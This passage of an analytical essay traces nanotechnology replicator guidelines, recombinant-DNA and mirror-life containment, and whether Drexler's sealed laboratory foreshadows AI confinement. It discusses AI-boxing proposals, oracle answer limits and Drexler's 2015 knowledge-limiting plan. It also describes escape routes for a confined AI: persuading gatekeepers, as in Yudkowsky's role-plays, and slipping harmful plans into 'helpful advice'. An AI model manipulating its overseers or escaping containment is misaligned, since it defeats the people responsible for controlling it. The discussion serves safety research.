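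The wording no longer mentions a sealed laboratory. "Controlled circumstances" could include one, but could equally mean a guarded factory or a machine that runs only on a special fuel. The scorecards do not specify who would approve an exception, beyond a general provision for regulators to give approvals when necessary.

The Guidelines' professional scorecard has eight items and a maximum of 40 points. A developer who built replicators without approval would lose five points for using them in a manufacturing system and five for lacking approval, but could still score 30 with full marks on everything else. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and satellite-radio entrepreneur, pointed out that the Guidelines included no explanation of how to use the scores.

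Version 6 of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, April 2006) replaced the term "self-replicating machine" with "autonomous replicator" but kept the definition almost word for word. An autonomous replicator contains both the equipment and the instructions needed to build another like itself. Jacobstein used "non-autonomous replicator" for a machine that can copy itself only while receiving instructions from outside. He thought responsible organisations could make these safe enough for medicine, environmental monitoring and perhaps an "immune system" against hostile replicators.

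Jacobstein kept the rule against replicators for ordinary manufacturing. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) quotes a statement from version 6 that calls for "inherently safe system designs requiring no autonomous replication". The change from version 4 was therefore smaller than the new vocabulary suggests, but it allowed for the defensive machines that Kurzweil wanted. Jacobstein also conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. Stopping such a person might require active monitoring and an immune system, a conclusion close to Drexler's in 1986.

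Rothblatt (2006) wanted to go further. In an article in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, based on a 2005 talk, she complained that nearly half of the Guidelines dealt with self-replication even though their authors considered it unnecessary and unlikely. She proposed a treaty organisation with the exclusive right to produce self-replicating machines. It would run competing laboratories in three regions of the world, sell the products to its members, and monitor nanotechnology companies in their countries. This would concentrate the worst risks in a few highly visible places. Her plan has the same aim as Drexler's container but relies on ownership and inspection. It is also more exposed to political failure, since a government could leave the treaty or cheat.

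### Did anyone adopt the Guidelines?

The drafters hoped that organisations funding molecular nanotechnology would adopt their rules. Zyvex, an early nanotechnology company, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Zyvex's chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, urged grant-making agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced work. The endorsement was hardly independent, because Merkle and Freitas, who had helped write the Guidelines, worked for Zyvex.

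No government, funding agency or professional body appears to have taken up Von Ehr's suggestion. Jacobstein's history of the Guidelines lists workshops, congressional testimony and more than a dozen reviewers, but no adoption by any such body. Jacobstein does mention that Forrest, who wrote the 1989 plan, cited the Guidelines at a Senate roundtable in April 2006. He admitted that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation of industry had "made acceptance difficult", but he believed the Guidelines had succeeded in starting a discussion.

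Forrest had also hoped that established standards organisations would write the first safety rules. The Foresight Institute later joined the nanotechnology work of the International Organization for Standardization. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* describes progress there as "glacial", with no ratified definition of "nanotechnology" after three years.

James Lewis, a biochemist who helped the Foresight Institute publish version 6, thought rules for replicators had come too early. Biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975 because the technology already existed and they had put some experiments on hold until they settled the question. But Lewis expected self-replicating nanotechnology to be decades away, and saw no work in the following decade that depended on knowing how to stop such machines from escaping. He thought regulators should turn to the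 nanomaterials already on sale, some of which might harm people or the environment, and that this would also be good practice for later.

Lewis's forecast for that decade was right, and it explains the lack of interest better than any flaw in the Guidelines does. Companies had little reason to accept restrictions on machines they could not build. But Lewis also predicted that people would not discuss the subject seriously until they agreed that the technology was likely to arrive soon, whereas Forrest wanted an agency operating before the first assembler worked. Both are possible only if there is enough warning before the first assembler to set up the agency. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that close observers would probably get such a warning, but a government would still have to act on it in time.

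## Is it a precedent for containing biological and AI research?

Biologists were combining physical barriers with weakened organisms ten years before Drexler published his design. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. The guidelines were binding on researchers the agency funded. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary well-run laboratory) to P4 (with airlocks, sealed cabinets and exit showers). They also set three levels of biological containment for work with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain. An EK2 strain had to be weak enough that, outside special laboratory conditions, the foreign DNA would survive in no more than one cell in 100 million. For EK3, researchers had to confirm this in animals.

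Laboratories could trade one kind of containment for the other. To put primate DNA into bacteria, they needed either P3 rooms and an EK3 strain or P4 rooms and an EK2 strain.

Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama in Birmingham developed the first EK2 strain, χ1776. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, and without a supply of the acid the cells burst as they grew. Drexler's replicators that depend on an artificial "vitamin" work on the same principle. His notes to chapter 11 do not cite the guidelines, so the book does not prove that he borrowed the idea. But he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976, when Cambridge delayed the riskier experiments for months while it debated them, so he is unlikely to have missed the subject.

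If there is a precedent here, biology set it for nanotechnology. Drexler added a container that no person enters and that destroys its contents automatically. A P4 laboratory, by contrast, depends on staff who go in and out every day and can make mistakes or carry things home.

### Mirror life

The replicator biologists now fear most in this way is a mirror bacterium. Many of life's molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues thought it was probably at least a decade away in "Confronting risks of mirror life" (*Science*, December 2024).

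Scientists feared that a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, could infect people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might hardly respond to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could still find food, since some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. It would therefore have the two features that make gray goo frightening, a wide food supply and few natural enemies.

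Adamala and her colleagues did not think laboratory containment would be enough. Making a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, as χ1776 did, would reduce the risk of an accident. But people make mistakes, and anyone who obtained a contained strain could use it to develop one without the safeguard. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed how far short of a living cell such research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, is a difficult case because it could help produce long-lasting drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium.

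A sealed assembler laboratory would be a better container than a P4 room, if anyone could build one. A workspace 50 micrometres wide has room for about 65,000 bacteria of a cubic micrometre each, enough to find out what a mirror strain can eat. But it would not prevent misuse, because a genome sequence and the steps for assembling the cell could leave the laboratory as data.

In chapter 12 of his book, Drexler argued against trying to stop dangerous research altogether. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, he wrote, and computing leads to AI in the same way. Each step brings medical, military or economic benefits, so governments would struggle to agree on where to stop. His argument is weaker for mirror life. Creating a mirror cell that can copy itself is a fairly clear point to stop before, and chemists can make mirror molecules for medicine without creating one. Abstaining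 would therefore sacrifice little, which helps to explain why so many scientists prefer it to containment.

### What *Engines of Creation* says about AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, traced the idea of confining a superintelligent system in sealed hardware to "scientific visionaries such as Eric Drexler" in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012). Citing *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that Drexler had suggested confining "transhuman machines" so that people could study and use their outputs safely.

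The book does not support treating the sealed laboratories as a precedent for containing AI research. Chapter 5 is about AI, chapter 11 discusses the dangers of AI and replicators together, and chapter 12 considers what to do about both, but none proposes confining an AI system. Drexler thought early replicators would be easy to isolate precisely because they would have no intelligence.

AI appears in Drexler's account of the sealed laboratories as a user. He wanted "automated engineering systems" to compete alongside engineers and hobbyists in the contests between hostile replicators and active shields. An AI system in that role would be outside the wall and would receive all the data sent out of the laboratory.

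The AI hardware Drexler described would also be too big for the sealed laboratory. In a note to chapter 5, he estimated that a device imitating the human brain would take up a little less than a cubic centimetre, about 15 million times the volume of a workspace 50 micrometres wide. He mentioned laboratories of various sizes, so a larger container is conceivable. But the fast AI system he described, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that thinks a million times faster than a person, would use 15 megawatts and need three tons of cooling water a minute, which would be hard to supply through a wall that lets no matter out.

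For AI, Drexler relied on making the systems trustworthy. People would have to find ways "to make them law-abiding citizens", and his main method was redundancy. He illustrated it with a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables, the bridge falls if two break on the same day, which should happen about once in 24 years. With ten cables, six would have to break on the same day, or about once in 30 billion years. (Drexler gave "about ten years" and "over ten million years", and the web edition notes that a reader found a problem with the arithmetic.)

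These figures assume that the cables break independently. If a storm snaps all of them once a century, the bridge will last about a century no matter how many it has. Drexler understood this and recommended combining parts of different designs. He cited research at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which several programmers solved the same problem separately and their programs then voted on the answer. He expected an advanced AI system to consist of many parts too, some proposing ideas and others rejecting them, including on ethical grounds. Whole systems would watch one another, much as the branches of a government do. He added in a note that not all of them had to be trustworthy, as long as some were and could help people plan precautions against the rest.

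The difficulty with this plan is that AI systems that learn from similar data by similar methods may share a fault, and the system doing the checking will then miss it. Chapter 11 recommends diversity but offers no way to measure how diverse a group of AI systems is.

### Vinge's reply to a proposal the book does not contain

The attribution to Drexler is older than Yampolskiy's chapter. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and soon end the human era. Vinge reported that Drexler thought people could confine "such transhuman devices" and examine and use their results safely. The essay cites *Engines of Creation* for Drexler's technical forecasts but gives no separate source for his view on confinement.

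Yampolskiy's summary follows this sentence closely, including the unusual word "transhuman", and he quotes Vinge's reply immediately afterwards. He probably took the claim from Vinge and cited the book as its source.

Vinge may still have reported Drexler's opinion correctly. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalled that in about 1990 he had outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler put it off. Vinge could have heard about these ideas in conversation, which would explain how he came to answer a proposal that Drexler had not published, but this is a guess.

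Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, able to exchange only limited data with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The prisoner in this example is only a faster human, but Vinge expected a truly superhuman mind to differ from ours in kind. A dog's mind, he argued, would not gain human insight by running at high speed for a thousand years.

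The speed argument is less decisive than it looks. At a million to one, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner could plan for ten years in little more than five minutes of the masters' time, but they could read perhaps two or three pages of its advice in those minutes, and they would be free to stop reading. The argument therefore works best if the masters keep coming back for more advice over weeks or months. They probably would, since they built the system to get advice.

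Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. This argument applies to any restriction, but Drexler's sealed laboratory had less of the problem because a chemist could build anything inside it.

### When the information is dangerous

Drexler could allow information out of the sealed laboratory because the objects inside could not craft it to mislead the chemists reading it. Instruments would record where the atoms were, and the data would be dangerous only if people misused it.

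A confined AI system itself writes the messages that leave its container. People want its answers, but an answer may persuade them to do something unwise or include a plan whose harmful part they do not notice. In a note to chapter 5, Drexler warned that a machine able to converse like a person would have to be able to "plot and scheme", and might persuade people to give it more information and ability. He pointed out that clever people have done great harm with words alone.

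An AI system is also information itself. When Drexler explained in chapter 12 why inspectors could not enforce a ban on AI, he noted that its software would be intangible. The sealed laboratory is a poor model for containing AI mainly because its walls block matter but let data through, so they would stop any replicator but not a copy of a program.

Drexler's device would be perfectly safe if it blocked information as well, but without its wires a chemist could not use it. The philosopher David Chalmers described the same problem for AI in 2010. He considered a "leakproof" arrangement in which developers would keep the first advanced AI systems in simulated worlds until they understood how the systems tended to behave. As Yampolskiy summarises him, Chalmers thought this safer than giving AI a physical body, though not foolproof. But he said that a completely leakproof system would be "impossible,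 or at least pointless", because nobody could interact with it or even observe it.

The remaining question is how much information to let out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an "oracle" that only answers questions, and Yampolskiy notes that developers could limit its answers further, to "yes", "no" and "unknown". Twenty such answers can distinguish about 3.5 billion possibilities, which is less information than seven random letters contain. That is too little to smuggle out a replicator design or much of an argument. But a single false "yes" could still do great damage if the question was whether a design is safe.

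A channel that allows ordinary conversation is much riskier. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this in role-plays where he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. According to Yampolskiy, he succeeded in three out of five, using only text. Five games cannot show how often trained staff would give in, but they do show that a sensible person can be persuaded, and a superintelligence could be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

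Yampolskiy accepted most of these objections but still thought confinement worth pursuing. He wrote that nobody had proved it impossible, and compared it to prisons, which make society safer even though some people escape from maximum-security ones. He expected confinement to help mainly in the early stages, by giving people "a little more time to prepare a better response". Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, had already proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, hoping that it might delay the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefits.

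The comparison with prisons is too reassuring in one respect, because police can usually catch an escaped prisoner, while people worried about superintelligence fear an escape that nobody can reverse. The argument about time is still sound, though it depends on whether anyone uses the time well. Drexler made the same argument for the sealed laboratory.

### Drexler's own plan for AI

Drexler finally wrote up his ideas about untrustworthy AI in a 2015 report, while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report assumes that AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, that nobody understands what is inside them, that people will use them widely regardless, and that no complete solution is ready. Most of its methods limit what an AI system knows, and it does not propose a sealed box.

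Developers would first use a capable AI system to produce the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects. (The "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be described.) Facts take up space and can be taught later, so the smallest learner should contain very few of them. It could not work out the missing facts through intelligence alone, such as whether its users spoke Chinese or English.

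The developers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one narrow subject and record everything they taught it. One copy might become superhumanly good at designing hypersonic aircraft without learning any human language or politics. Drexler also suggested starting each task from the same saved state, so that the system would carry nothing over from earlier work. For larger problems, developers would link several specialists and add another to discuss the task with users and translate it into engineering terms.

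This is nearly the opposite of the sealed laboratory, which placed no limit on what its users could put into an experiment or learn from it. It also answers Vinge better than a stronger barrier would, because his prisoner knows the masters' language and understands what they want. A system that has never encountered language or people would be poorly equipped to manipulate anyone.

Drexler wrote that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" in themselves, because someone could combine harmless specialists into a system with dangerous general abilities. It may also be hard to judge how much a system could infer about the world from the problems it receives. The specialist that talks to users has to know their language, so some risk of persuasion remains. Developers would also have to start using the techniques while their AI systems were still harmless, or go back to an earlier, harmless version.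 The first assemblers presented a similar problem, because no sealed laboratory could have held them.

Keeping knowledge from AI systems has also become less practical. In 2015, Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separated the ability to learn from the knowledge learned, and that developers had good scientific reasons to keep it that way. The leading models have since acquired much of their ability from enormous collections of human writing, so they contain a great deal of knowledge about people before anyone gives them a task. Removing that knowledge would take away much of what customers pay for.

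Drexler hoped that the methods in his 2015 report would gain time to study the deeper problems of controlling AI, and perhaps provide safe AI tools to help solve them. In 1986 he had similarly wanted to use assemblers to build defences against assemblers. The two plans share this strategy, but the report does not mention the sealed laboratory, so there is no documented evidence that the earlier plan led to the later one.
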